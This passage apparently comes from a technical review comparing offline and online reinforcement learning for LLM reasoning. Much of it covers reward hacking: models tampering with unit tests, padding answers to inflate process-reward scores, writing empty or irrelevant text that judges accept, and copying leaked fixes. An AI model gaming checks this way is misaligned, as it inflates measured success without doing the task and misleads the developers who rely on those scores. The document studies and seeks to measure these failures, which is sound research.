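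Many proofs have the demanding requirement that the data cover every policy the model could represent, because training might end at any of them. If the data policy gives each token in a 1,000-token trace a probability of one half, a policy that always writes that trace is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, times as likely to produce it. Offline reinforcement learning often handles poor coverage with *pessimism*, which treats poorly covered choices as bad. Jia and colleagues point out that this remedy also applies when the data contain only final rewards.

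An offline method fits its equation on traces from the data policy, but its success depends on how well the equation holds on traces the trained policy would generate. Jia and colleagues prove a change-of-measure result that bounds the error on the trained policy's traces by the error on the data policy's traces, times a factor that depends on trace length and step-level coverage. They conclude that learning from final rewards takes at most polynomially more data, in the length of the trace, than learning from a reward at every step.

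Yuan and colleagues, who developed TBRM, simplified this proof, tightened the factor and used it to show that their method converges. The proof assumes that the traces are independent samples from a single data policy and that the model can represent the optimal soft Q-function exactly, which theorists call *realisability*. Under these and some technical conditions, the trained policy falls short of the best KL-penalised policy by at most about

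√( H · C · ( β²ε + H² · d / n ) ),

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Here H is the number of tokens in a trace, n the number of traces, d a measure of the model's complexity, and ε the amount by which the final training loss exceeds its minimum. C is the coverage term. Traces twice as long require eight times as many of them to keep the part with n at the same level.

The proof allows arbitrary off-policy data, but the bound is useful only if C is reasonably small. Yuan and colleagues define C with an average ratio instead of a maximum, but their C still covers every policy in the class and is just as large in the 1,000-token example.

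The change-of-measure result is also less useful for text than for problems where many histories lead to the same state. In chess, for example, different orders of moves can lead to the same position. When histories merge like this, step-level coverage can be exponentially better than coverage of whole traces. A language model's state is the entire text so far, so two traces that differ at one token never share a state again. The probability of reaching the last token of a trace is then the probability of writing the whole trace, which makes the step-level and trace-level ratios equal. The theorem still holds for plain text, but it doesn't remove the need to cover whole traces.

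Brantley and colleagues assume less about the data policy in their bound for A*-PO. They assume that the model can represent the best policy, that log-ratios stay bounded, and that the reference policy solves every training problem with probability at least v, where v is above zero. The part of the bound that concerns the stored value estimates is proportional to (m²/N)^¼, where N is the number of stored answers per problem and m is the smaller of exp(1/β) − 1 and 1/v. When β is small and v is 2%, m is 50. Lowering v to 1% would double m, so keeping this part of the bound the same would take four times as many stored answers.

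The other parts shrink only as the policy generates new traces. Under the usual optimiser guarantees, halving the part that shrinks slowest takes 256 times as many traces. This is a worst-case figure, and real training is much faster. The proof shows that a model with some chance of solving every problem needs no special exploration strategy, but it relies on fresh traces throughout, so it doesn't apply to a fixed set.

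The GRPO improvement bound of Mroueh and colleagues penalizes distance from the policy that generated the traces more heavily on hard problems. The penalty's weight is proportional to (1 − σ)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This ratio is 1 at a success rate of 50% and 6.1 at 2%.

None of these results helps with the problem whose 20 recorded attempts all failed. The data policy solves this problem in 2% of attempts, so it covers the correct solutions, but the data set doesn't contain any. The same 20 failures could have come from a problem that the model can never solve, and an offline method can't distinguish the two cases using these traces alone. The theorems describe what happens with enough traces, but developers can't easily measure C or d for a large network, so they can't calculate how many would be enough.

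### Never, occasionally or always renewing the traces

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, come closest to isolating the effect of fresh traces. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on NuminaMath, a large set of math problems with known answers. A separate copy of the model generated the traces. In separate runs, they updated this copy after every training step, every 10 steps, every 100 steps or never. For each problem, they paired a random correct answer with a random wrong one, and skipped the problem if either kind was missing. They also ran GRPO, updating the copy after every step.

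| Method | Generating copy updated | MATH500 | NuminaMath test | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| DPO | Never | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| DPO | Every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| DPO | Every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| DPO | Every step | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | Every step | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Without fresh samples, DPO gained 6.3 points on MATH500 and 2.5 on NuminaMath, about half of the 11.3 and 5.7 points it gained with continuously renewed samples. Renewing the samples every 100 steps produced practically the full gain. The differences among the four runs with renewal are too small to rank them. The three-point gap on NuminaMath between never renewing and renewing is clearer because the standard errors there are only about half a point, but these errors reflect variation among sampled answers, not among repeated training runs.

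Fully online training thus seems unnecessary in this setting, but training without any fresh samples hurts performance. Missing correct solutions and the model's shift toward text that was never scored could both contribute, but the experiment doesn't show how much each does. In a related online run, Lanchantin and colleagues had to skip roughly half of the NuminaMath samples in each batch. With fixed traces, a problem that lacks a usable pair never gains one.

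Lanchantin and colleagues' tests of the loss offer a hint about unscored text. A common remedy for falling probabilities in DPO is an extra term that rewards imitation of the correct answers. They tried it in the runs with renewed traces and found no benefit, which they attribute to the correct answers not having lost much probability. The offline runs by Oh and colleagues used different models and another loss, but the contrast with them would be expected if fresh traces limit this shift in probability.

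Part of the advantage over offline DPO may come from updating the reference policy rather than from fresh samples. In some runs, Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference policy together with the generating copy, which lets the model move further from its starting point. They also found that online DPO on mathematics could collapse into very short answers if the reference policy stayed fixed.

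Renewing the samples may also make the model's output less varied. The entropy of the next-token distribution, a measure of how varied the model's choices are, fell sharply in every mathematics run with renewal. It didn't fall in the offline run, but Lanchantin and colleagues measured it there on text from the starting model, so the trained model's own output may have become less varied too.

They repeated the comparison on open-ended requests from users, with a reward model in place of the answer checker. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of such requests judged by GPT-4, rose from 27.3% to 53.2% with offline DPO, 81.6% with an update every 10 steps and 83.1% with one every step. Updating every 100 steps was too unstable. The model got through the 1,000 training prompts in 32 steps, so an interval of 100 would have meant about three passes over answers from the same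 old model. How long a developer can wait between renewals evidently depends on the task and the amount of data as well as on the number of updates.

Mroueh and colleagues (ICLR 2026) varied how often GRPO updates the copy of the model that generates answers. In their first experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with 16 answers per problem. Standard GRPO, which updates this copy at every step, was unstable and reached at most 45%. With an update every ten steps, training was stable and reached 50%. Standard GRPO also reached 50% once they excluded groups in which all answers had the same reward, so the result doesn't show that older traces are better.

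Another version tested updates the generating copy every time but trains on each batch ten times. Its accuracy rose more slowly over one pass through the problems than that of the other versions. The traces can be up to nine updates old both in this version and in the one that updates the copy every ten steps, but the latter trains on ten different batches instead of the same batch ten times. At this small scale, having a variety of traces seems to have mattered more than having the latest model write them.

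The second experiment started from a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and used about 40,000 problems. Accuracy on MATH500, averaged over training, was 85.2% with an update at every step and 84.7% with one every ten steps. In both cases, the best score on AIME24 was about 32%, up from 29%. Every run in both experiments used new traces, so these results don't show how well training works on a fixed data set.

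A lag of ten steps is small compared with the roughly 400 updates in the programming experiment in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) offers a possible reason why methods like GRPO tolerate some delay. It interprets each update as one gradient step towards the solution of a KL-penalised problem whose reference is the current policy. The reference then becomes the updated policy. The solution doesn't depend on where the traces came from, as with the whole-trace equation behind A*-PO, but a step based on few traces can still be a poor one.

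None of these experiments trains a value network, so the loss of about half the gain, measured with DPO, may not carry over to OREO or DQO. Learned values could narrow the gap by extracting more from each failed trace, or widen it by going out of date. OREO's three rounds on the 1.5B model are the closest test, but each round added both training and new traces. A matched experiment would give a second OREO run the same number of updates on only the original traces.

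## Exploiting answer checkers and unit tests

Fresh traces help only if the verifier scores them correctly. Answer checkers and unit tests sometimes accept wrong solutions, and training then rewards these as much as correct ones. A model that learns to write such wrong solutions raises its measured reward without solving more problems, which is called reward exploitation or reward hacking. Offline training never runs the verifier on new answers, so it might exploit fewer of the verifier's errors than PPO or GRPO does.

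### The optimum is the same for every algorithm

The best policy under the KL-penalised objective is the reference policy with each answer's probability reweighted by exp(r/β), where r is the reward. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem in 30% of attempts and gives a wrong answer that the checker accepts in another 0.1%. Both earn a reward of 1, so the reweighting multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and their ratio stays at 300 to 1. The exploit therefore makes up about 0.3% of accepted answers both before training and at the optimum, for any β above zero. OREO, DQO, PPO and GRPO would all give this same share if they reached the optimum of this objective. Resetting the reference policy during training, as ReVal does, wouldn't change the ratio, because each new optimum keeps the ratio of its reference policy.

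In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) call this optimum a filter. It changes how often the model writes accepted answers, but not the relative frequencies of those answers.

The ratio is constant only within a problem, so exploits can still become a larger share of accepted answers across problems. Suppose the model never solves a second, harder problem but writes an exploit for it 1% of the time. With equal numbers of attempts at the two problems, exploits make up 1.1/31.1, or 3.5%, of accepted answers before training. At a small β, the best policy writes accepted answers almost every time on both problems. Exploits then make up 0.3% of accepted answers on the first problem and 100% on the second, or about half overall. Better credit assignment wouldn't prevent this, because only the exploit earns a reward on the second problem.

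### How training can depart from the optimum

Offline and online methods can differ only in how they come to learn an exploit. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of using an exploit, a set of 20 recorded attempts has only a 2% chance of containing it. Online training keeps sampling, so it has more chances to find the exploit. Once an update makes the exploit more likely, later batches contain more examples of it, which reinforce it further, whereas the number of examples in a fixed data set never grows. This feedback is most dangerous with little or no KL penalty, because the penalty pulls the exploit's probability back towards its original value.

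However, the 2% applies to an exploit that works on a single problem. Some exploits, such as tampering with the tests, work on almost every problem. If one of these occurs in 0.1% of attempts, a data set with 20 attempts at each of 10,000 problems contains about 200 examples. An offline method rewards all of them as correct solutions. It also generates no answers during training, so the developer must sample from the model and check the results with a sounder verifier to find out whether it has begun to use the exploit more widely.

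Li and colleagues (not the team that developed SP³O) tested how much it matters whether problems share an exploit. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems, a setup small enough to calculate the probability of every possible answer exactly. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct product and one particular wrong answer. In some runs every problem had its own accepted wrong answer, and in others several or all problems shared one. The verifier had the same number of errors in every run.

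Before reinforcement learning, exploits made up 12.8% of accepted answers. After online policy-gradient training without a KL penalty, they made up 2.5% when each problem had its own exploit and 16.0% when all problems shared one, though the shared-exploit figure ranged from 2% to 56% across runs. The contrast was much clearer with GRPO and groups of eight answers, where the exploits' share fell by about 10 percentage points when each problem had its own exploit and rose by 66 points when all problems shared one.

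The number of problems that share an exploit matters because all the problems train the same parameters. If the checker accepts a wrong answer on one problem, that answer becomes more likely on other problems too, and if the checker rejects it, the answer becomes less likely. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing the exploit no longer mattered. At the highest learning rates, even exploits specific to one problem became more common. Offline methods also train shared parameters, so similar effects could occur, but this experiment covered only online training and two-digit answers.

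A weak KL penalty can also cause departures. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that if a model can't represent the ideal policy, a very small penalty strength β makes training favour whichever available policy gets the most answers accepted, however far it is from the reference policy. For example, on the problem with a 30% success rate, the model might be able to reach only two policies. One solves the problem 95% of the time and has a KL divergence of about 1.0. The other writes the exploit 99% of the time and has a divergence of about 6.8.

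| β | Objective, policy that solves the problem | Objective, policy that exploits the checker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 (OREO and DQO) | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| 0.001 (A*-PO's regression) | 0.949 | 0.983 |
| 0 (many GRPO runs) | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The preference switches at a β of about 0.007. In this example, the outcome depends on the strength of the penalty, not on whether the method learns values. OREO and DQO are on the safer side, although they can calculate the penalty only on recorded traces.

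### Answer checkers in mathematics

Rule-based mathematics checkers leave little to exploit. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three of them in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, using answers from a 32B reasoning model and GPT-4o's judgements as the standard. Over 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct. Their main fault was rejecting about 14% of the correct answers, usually because of an unexpected format. Offline training could therefore reduce exploitation of such a checker only slightly.

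Language models used as judges recognise more of the correct answers, but they can accept answers with no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) shows that this happens even when the judge has a reference solution to compare with.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and used a 1.5B judge to recheck answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. This raised the average score on six benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3%. They then fine-tuned the judge. On a fixed test set, it then accepted 62% of the correct answers that the rules had missed, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. But after about 450 training iterations with the fine-tuned judge, the reward surged while GPT-4o's assessment of the same model's answers did not. GPT-4o's assessment later fell steeply, and benchmark accuracy collapsed. The best checkpoint from this run averaged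 55.6%, lower than with the original judge.

Most of the exploits were meaningless text or a single symbol. The judge had looked better on ordinary answers, so testing it on a fixed set did not reveal the problem. The starting model probably wrote few such answers, and an offline method would not have generated more. Fixed traces seem more likely to have helped here than in any of the other mathematics results.

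A more robust judge also solved the problem. When Huang and colleagues used a judge model that gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout a GRPO run. A language model, Qwen3-32B, also labeled the traces for PCL-Reasoner-V1.5, but because PCL-Reasoner-V1.5 was trained offline, it could only learn from errors already in those labels, not search for new ones.

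### Unit tests and online training

Unit tests accept wrong programs more often. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured the effect in GRPO runs without a KL penalty. Some runs used the original tests for 250 simple Python tasks from MBPP, about three per task, and the others used about a hundred extra tests per task from MBPP+. Zhang scored all the trained models on other problems with the more thorough tests.

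On Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. After 400 steps, the models trained with the better tests scored only 0.2 points higher on held-out problems, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.4 to +0.7. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 suspect programs and confirmed that about half were wrong. The others failed for reasons such as faulty tests or time limits.

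The untrained models already wrote most of the same wrong outputs. How often a task rewarded suspect programs during training correlated strongly (0.80) with a check Zhang made before training. GRPO thus seems to have kept the starting models' errors without amplifying them, much as the filter argument predicts. Traces recorded from the starting model would contain the same wrong programs at about the same rate, so an offline method would have little to improve on here. Two other small models gave similar results, and the share of suspect programs fell in one of them. Results could differ with larger models or longer training.

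Exploits that work on many problems can spread much further. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Khalifa, Khan and colleagues asked models to combine given numbers to reach a target, and let them edit both the solution file and the test file. An exact check, which was not used in training, recorded whether the model had really solved the problem. When they trained eight models directly with GRPO, six improved at the task and two learned to exploit the tests. One of the two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, eventually exploited them in about 60% of its answers.

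*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports GRPO runs that started from models already trained to imitate some exploits. In one set of runs, 69.5% of answers were accepted at the start and 30.5% were correct. After 320 sampled answers per run, 99.4% were accepted and 2.2% were correct. Exploits rose from 56% to 98% of accepted answers. If they had stayed at 56% while acceptance rose, about 44% of answers would have been correct.

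A formula from Li and colleagues helps to explain this. When each problem has its own parameters, plain policy-gradient training changes the logarithm of the ratio between two accepted answers at a rate proportional to

(π₁ − π₂) · (1 − V),

where π₁ and π₂ are their probabilities and V is the share of all answers that the verifier accepts. The more likely answer therefore pulls further ahead. At 0.1% against 30%, this favours the correct answer. If exploits are already more common than correct answers, it favours the exploit.

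*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on its model of that name, describes large coding agents that passed repository-repair tasks by finding the published fix instead of working out their own. Xiaomi trained the model on examples of good behaviour before reinforcement learning and removed leaked solutions from the task environments. It then had another agent search for remaining weaknesses until it found none. Offline training would still need most of this work, because traces recorded in environments that leak solutions would contain the copied fixes.

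Comparing finished models gives only indirect evidence about training methods. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests for coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, so any program that passes must be exploiting the tests. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of tasks based on real software repositories, but only 2.9% of a set based on shorter competition problems. On another set, stricter instructions lowered its rate from 92% to 1%. The rate depends heavily on the task and the prompt, and the benchmark doesn't show how training produced the behaviour.

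*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 and Olmo3, both trained by reinforcement learning with verifiers, sometimes listed the answers to individual cases when asked to infer a general rule. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which had no such training, did not. This suggests that training against verifiers can encourage exploitation, but the two groups also differ in other ways, and neither represents offline value learning.

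### Exploits inherited from fixed traces

Khalifa and colleagues also studied the effect of exploits in fixed data. They collected about 16,000 solutions to Countdown problems from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. About 1.2% of these had passed by exploiting the tests. They fine-tuned the models on this set before training them with GRPO.

The models' exploitation rates were close to zero after fine-tuning, but several models began to exploit the tests within 100 steps of GRPO. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not exploited the tests when trained with GRPO alone, reached an exploitation rate of 96% in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B's rate stayed near zero even with the contaminated fine-tuning.

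The fixed-data stage kept exploits about as rare as they were in the data, as the ratio argument predicts, and online training then amplified them. But the fixed-data stage used ordinary imitation, so the experiment doesn't show how an offline value method would behave. OREO or DQO would learn that these traces earn the full reward. Khalifa and colleagues noticed that o4-mini sometimes exploited the tests when it couldn't find a solution. On some hard problems, the exploit may therefore be the only accepted trace, and an offline method would raise its probability above that of every recorded failure. The exploit could then spread to other problems through the shared parameters.

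The share of exploits in the data also affected exploitation during GRPO. In another experiment, the team varied this share from 5% to 20% in data sets of 2,000 traces. Qwen2.5-3B's exploitation rate levelled off at about 19% with a 5% share, compared with 45% to 52% with higher shares. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% in every case, but took longer when the data contained fewer exploits. Removing some of the exploits therefore can't be relied on to prevent the problem.

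Removing every exploit before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worked much better. Exploitation stayed near zero throughout GRPO, and the model legitimately solved about 78% of problems, more than with any other remedy tested.

With fixed data, a developer can check all the traces once, by hand or with a resource-intensive verifier, and then use them for many training runs. Online training keeps producing new answers, so the same check would have to run throughout. This practical advantage applies equally to OREO, DQO, DPO and imitation, and it depends on having a sounder verifier that recognises the exploits.

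### A small KL divergence can hide exploitation

In Brantley and colleagues' experiments on MATH, the 7B model trained with A*-PO ended with a KL divergence of 0.078 from the starting model, compared with 0.133 for PPO and 0.172 for GRPO. KL divergence measures how far the model's output has moved, but not whether it moved towards correct answers or towards exploiting the checker.

If 0.078 is the divergence per answer, an exploit could grow from 0.1% to about 3% of all answers, or the model could use it every time on about 1% of problems and leave the rest unchanged. If the figure is an average per token, it allows far larger changes. Brantley and colleagues did not compare their checker with a sounder one, so their results don't show how often any of the methods exploited it.

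A stronger KL penalty does not always reduce exploitation. In the multiplication experiment, training without a penalty lowered the share of exploits that worked on only one problem, and accuracy reached 98%. With a penalty of β = 0.3, the share of these exploits did not change, and accuracy reached only 82%. The penalty keeps the model close to its starting behavior, which includes exploits as well as correct answers. It helps when training would otherwise make exploits more common, which can happen when the same exploit works on many problems.

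### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to train an offline value method and PPO or GRPO on the same flawed verifier and then score both with a more reliable one. The closest studies use DPO or similar methods with learned reward models, and their results conflict. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), PPO exploited the reward model and did worse than offline DPO. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), however, reports that cautious offline DPO made exploitation worse in a later online stage.

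Researchers already have most of what they need for a direct test. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes training a 4B model on deliberately weakened verifiers while an exact one scores every answer it generates. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses a similar design for code, with a leaky evaluator for GRPO and a strict one for auditing. A comparison could use Zhang's two sets of tests for errors specific to single tasks, and Countdown-Code for an exploit that works on every problem. For each of them, it would need at least these runs:

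| Training method | Traces | What the run would help to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| OREO or DQO | Fixed, from the starting model | Exploitation under offline value learning |
| GRPO's update | The same fixed traces | The effect of the learned values |
| GRPO and PPO | The same number, generated during training | The effect of fresh traces |
| OREO in several rounds | The same number in total, renewed between rounds | Whether value learning with renewed traces also amplifies exploits |

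All runs should start from the same model and use the same problems and β. Repeating the online runs without a KL penalty would show how much of any difference comes from the penalty. The offline runs should also be repeated with all exploits removed from the traces, and again with their share raised to 1% and 5%. Further runs with the sounder verifier as the reward would show how well each method learns when there is nothing to exploit.

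The main result would be the share of accepted answers that the sounder verifier rejects, calculated for each problem and then averaged. Researchers should compare methods at equal true accuracy, because a method that has barely changed the model will also have barely changed its exploitation rate. They would need large samples to detect rare exploits. With 64 answers to each of 250 problems, an exploit that occurs in 0.1% of answers would appear only about 16 times. They would also need several training runs per method, since Li and colleagues found large differences between runs with identical settings. *SimHack* (2026) describes a planned release of step-by-step records of GRPO runs on two sets of exploitable coding problems, with different random seeds and KL penalties, which could help researchers plan the online half.

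If OREO exploited the tests less than online GRPO, but GRPO's update exploited them just as little when applied to the same fixed traces, the benefit would come from the fixed data. If OREO exploited the tests less than both, that would be evidence that learned values themselves reduce exploitation.

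## Exploiting process rewards and learned values

A 0-or-1 check never rewards an exploit more than a correct answer, but a process reward model (PRM) can, because it scores every step. If training adds up the scores, twelve steps that score 0.9 each total 10.8 whether or not they solve the problem, and a thirteenth such step adds another 0.9.

The best policy under the KL penalty reweights the reference policy's answer probabilities by exp(r/β). If an exploit has a reward Δ higher than a correct solution, the ratio of exploits to correct solutions grows by a factor of exp(Δ/β). With a margin of 2 and β = 0.5, that factor is exp(4), or about 55. If the reference policy produces one exploit for every 300 correct solutions, the best policy produces about 55 for every 300, and exploits rise from 0.3% to 15% of the two combined. At β = 0.03, the setting in OREO and DQO, a margin of 0.17 makes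 the exploit about as common as the correct solution.

### Adding up step scores

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO. The reward was 5 for a correct answer, plus the PRM's score of at most 1 for each step. To label the PRM's training data, they sampled eight completions after each step and counted the step as correct if any of them reached the right answer. A step that adds nothing usually passes this test, because the model can still solve the problem afterwards.

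The trained model learned to pad its answers. In one answer about a number sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97. Each of the last steps was a single word or an emoji, and these still scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The answer earned 146.42 in total, so it must have had more than 140 steps, and the reward of 5 for correctness hardly mattered. The KL penalty does little to prevent this. At β = 0.1, which Gao and colleagues used, the reward for a step that scores 0.9 exceeds the penalty even if the reference policy would write that step only once in 8,000 times.

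The table gives accuracy on MATH in per cent, with greedy decoding and with sampling.

| Reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Correct answer only | 30.6 | 27.1 |
| Plus an outcome reward model | 30.6 | 27.1 |
| Plus summed step scores, after one pass | 11.2 | 14.7 |
| Plus step scores with Clip | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| Plus step scores with Delta | 30.7 | 28.0 |
| Plus step scores with both | 31.4 | 28.2 |

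The summed scores cut greedy accuracy to less than half the untrained model's after one pass through the problems. Normalising the scores only delayed the drop. Accuracy was 29.7% after two passes and 12.4% after five.

Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies:

- *Clip* subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero. Good steps then earn nothing and poor steps lose reward, so padding can't raise the total.
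- *Delta* replaces each score with the difference between it and the next step's score. Scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 become rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, and the last step of the solution earns only the reward for correctness. The step rewards add up to 0.9, the first step's score, however many steps follow.

Both remedies stopped the collapse. It is less clear whether the step scores then add anything, because the best version beat training on correct answers alone by 0.9 points, and each of those two results has a sampling error of about 0.65 points. However, combining the remedies also helped on five other models, with one exception in greedy decoding. Two older remedies, a fixed penalty per step and dividing the reward by length, still gave some artificially padded solutions a higher reward than the originals.

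### Taking the lowest score instead

When developers use a PRM to choose among finished solutions, they commonly judge each by its worst step, since one error can spoil a derivation. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule to training, in a method called PURE. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, and later steps get zero. Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.8, −0.5 and 0.7. Summing gives the first step a return of 1.9, whereas PURE gives the first three steps −0.5 and the last one 0. Ten more steps at 0.9 would raise the sum to 10.9 but leave PURE's returns for the first three steps unchanged. In practice, PURE approximates the minimum with a weighted sum that strongly favours low scores.

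On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with summed scores collapsed at step 25. The average over five benchmarks fell from 39.5% before training to about 30% by step 80. Summing rewarded the planning steps at the start of a solution and penalised the calculations, which contained the errors, so the model learned to plan without solving the problem.

PURE averaged 49.3% with the PRM alone, compared with 48.3% for training on an answer checker. It also needed about 30% as many steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH500. Adding known answers for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3%, but nearly all the gain came from AMC23. The score there rose from 60.0% to 82.5%, or nine more problems out of 40. On the other four benchmarks, the three versions averaged between 45.3% and 46.0%.

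These scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't show what happened later. At step 270 of the PRM-only run, the process reward kept rising while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. The model had begun to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The PRM scores each line using only the text up to that point, so a harmless line can score well even if no solution follows. Taking the minimum doesn't help here, because an answer with only one line has a high minimum if that line scores well. Summing step rewards encourages extra steps, while taking the minimum encourages answers with fewer steps that could go wrong. Cheng and colleagues saw exploitation in every PRM-only run.

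A poorly chosen baseline caused another exploit. When Cheng and colleagues averaged the other answers' rewards per step, the baseline penalised answers with many steps, and the model learned to put everything into one very long step. Another run, which trained Qwen2.5-7B with doubled process rewards, collapsed even though it also used an answer checker. At training step 361, the model started to produce long, repetitive answers that the checker accepted, and training collapsed at step 365. Treating answers as wrong when repetition was detected didn't help much, because the model found forms of repetition that the detector missed.

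PURE's PRM had looked strong before training. It set a new best score on ProcessBench, which tests how well PRMs find the first error in a solution. When it chose among 1,024 solutions from another model, accuracy on MATH was 62.6%, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that the usual evaluations don't cover traces optimised against the PRM's own score. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) therefore includes a test that trains policies on PRM feedback alone and measures how far the reward departs from true accuracy.

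### Exploits of newer process reward models

Generative PRMs, which write out their assessments, can also be exploited, although Cheng and colleagues hoped they would recognise empty answers. In *ScalePRM* (2025), Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached the maximum training reward within 50 to 100 steps by attempting the given problem and then appending an unrelated problem that it could solve. The PRM judged the whole response and gave it full marks. An outcome reward model also failed suddenly, but only at about step 400. The reward was not a sum of step scores, so limiting the total reward would not have prevented the exploit. *ScalePRM* prevented it by requiring exactly one marked answer with no text after it. With these rules, training with the best generative PRM produced a more accurate model than training on true answers did.

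*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compares a PRM trained without step labels with a supervised one. Policies exploited both, but they began exploiting the unsupervised PRM much later, and the policy trained with it stayed closer to the reference. With a fine-tuned variant of the unsupervised PRM, the policy avoided empty answers but then wrote its whole solution as one long step, as in Cheng and colleagues' experiment.

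### Step scores and values in offline training

The closest offline test added process scores to DQO, which then solved only seven more of the 1,319 problems on GSM8K and 16 more of the 5,000 on MATH. When the model sampled its answers, its MATH score fell from 24.8% to 24.7%.

Ji and colleagues used a scoring rule that left little to exploit. In a failed trace of n segments, each segment up to the last point with a successful completion earned 1/n. A failed trace therefore always earned less than the 1 given for a correct answer, however many segments it had. Because Ji and colleagues checked every completion against the true answer, the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of a flawed PRM.

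Partial credit, even when accurate, weakens the best policy's preference for correct traces over failed ones. If eight of the nine segments in a failed trace earn credit, the trace gets a reward of 0.89. At β = 0.03, the best policy favours a correct trace over this one by a factor of only about 40, compared with about 3 × 10¹⁴ under a 0-or-1 reward.

Summed PRM scores could mislead offline training too. Suppose the recorded traces have between 8 and 20 steps, each with a score of 0.9. Their returns range from 7.2 to 18, so an offline method would favour the longest traces, whether or not they are correct. The data contain no 140-step answers, so the method would never receive the reward for one, but it might still generalise towards longer answers.

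The values that OREO and DQO learn are safer than summed PRM scores because they predict the final reward instead of adding to it. Leaving aside the KL terms, the changes in value over a complete trace add up to the final reward minus the value of the prompt. If the network overrates one step by 0.3, later changes must cancel that 0.3 by the end of the trace. The overrated step still gets too much credit, but padding the trace with extra steps can't raise the total.

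Bootstrapping weakens this safeguard. Q-SFT, for example, builds its targets from the highest estimated value at the next state. If ten possible next steps all have a true value of 0.5 and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate averages about 0.65. The update passes this overestimate back to earlier steps, and a fixed data set has no new outcomes to correct it.

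### Overoptimisation without a separate scorer

Offline training can also make a model worse even without a separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied DPO, which uses a logistic loss, and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use a squared loss and a hinge loss. They studied preference learning rather than reasoning, training Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on people's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged how often the models' summaries beat those in the data set.

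As the KL divergence from the starting model grew, the win rate rose and then fell with all three losses. With weaker penalties, most runs of the 6.9B model peaked within the first quarter of one pass through the data. The decline was largest for the 1B model, while the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or none. Correcting for length, a known bias in such data, did not prevent the decline.

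*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) had earlier measured how true reward changes when reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling optimises a learned reward model. Rafailov and colleagues found that a formula from that work, in which quality depends on the square root of the KL divergence, also fitted their offline results. A simple quadratic in the same quantity fitted about as well, so the evidence that quality rises and then falls is stronger than the evidence for any particular formula.

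The cause differs from that of the PRM exploits, because training never queries a scorer on new text. As in offline training on mathematics, the data don't determine the probability of answers they don't contain. Rafailov and colleagues' smallest example has three possible answers, A, B and C, and two contradictory preferences, A over B and B over A. DPO's loss is equally low for a policy that splits its probability between A and B and for one that always writes C, which appears in neither preference.

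OREO and DQO similarly allow more than one solution on a single prompt, because they learn the value together with the policy. Suppose β = 0.5 and the reference policy writes a recorded correct answer 40% of the time, a recorded wrong one 40% of the time and unrecorded answers the remaining 20%. If the learned value of the prompt is 0.8, the whole-trace equation holds when the trained policy's shares are 60%, 8% and 32%. If the value is 1.0, it holds at 40%, 5% and 55%. Both solutions fit the recorded traces perfectly, so which one training reaches depends on what the value network has learned from other prompts.

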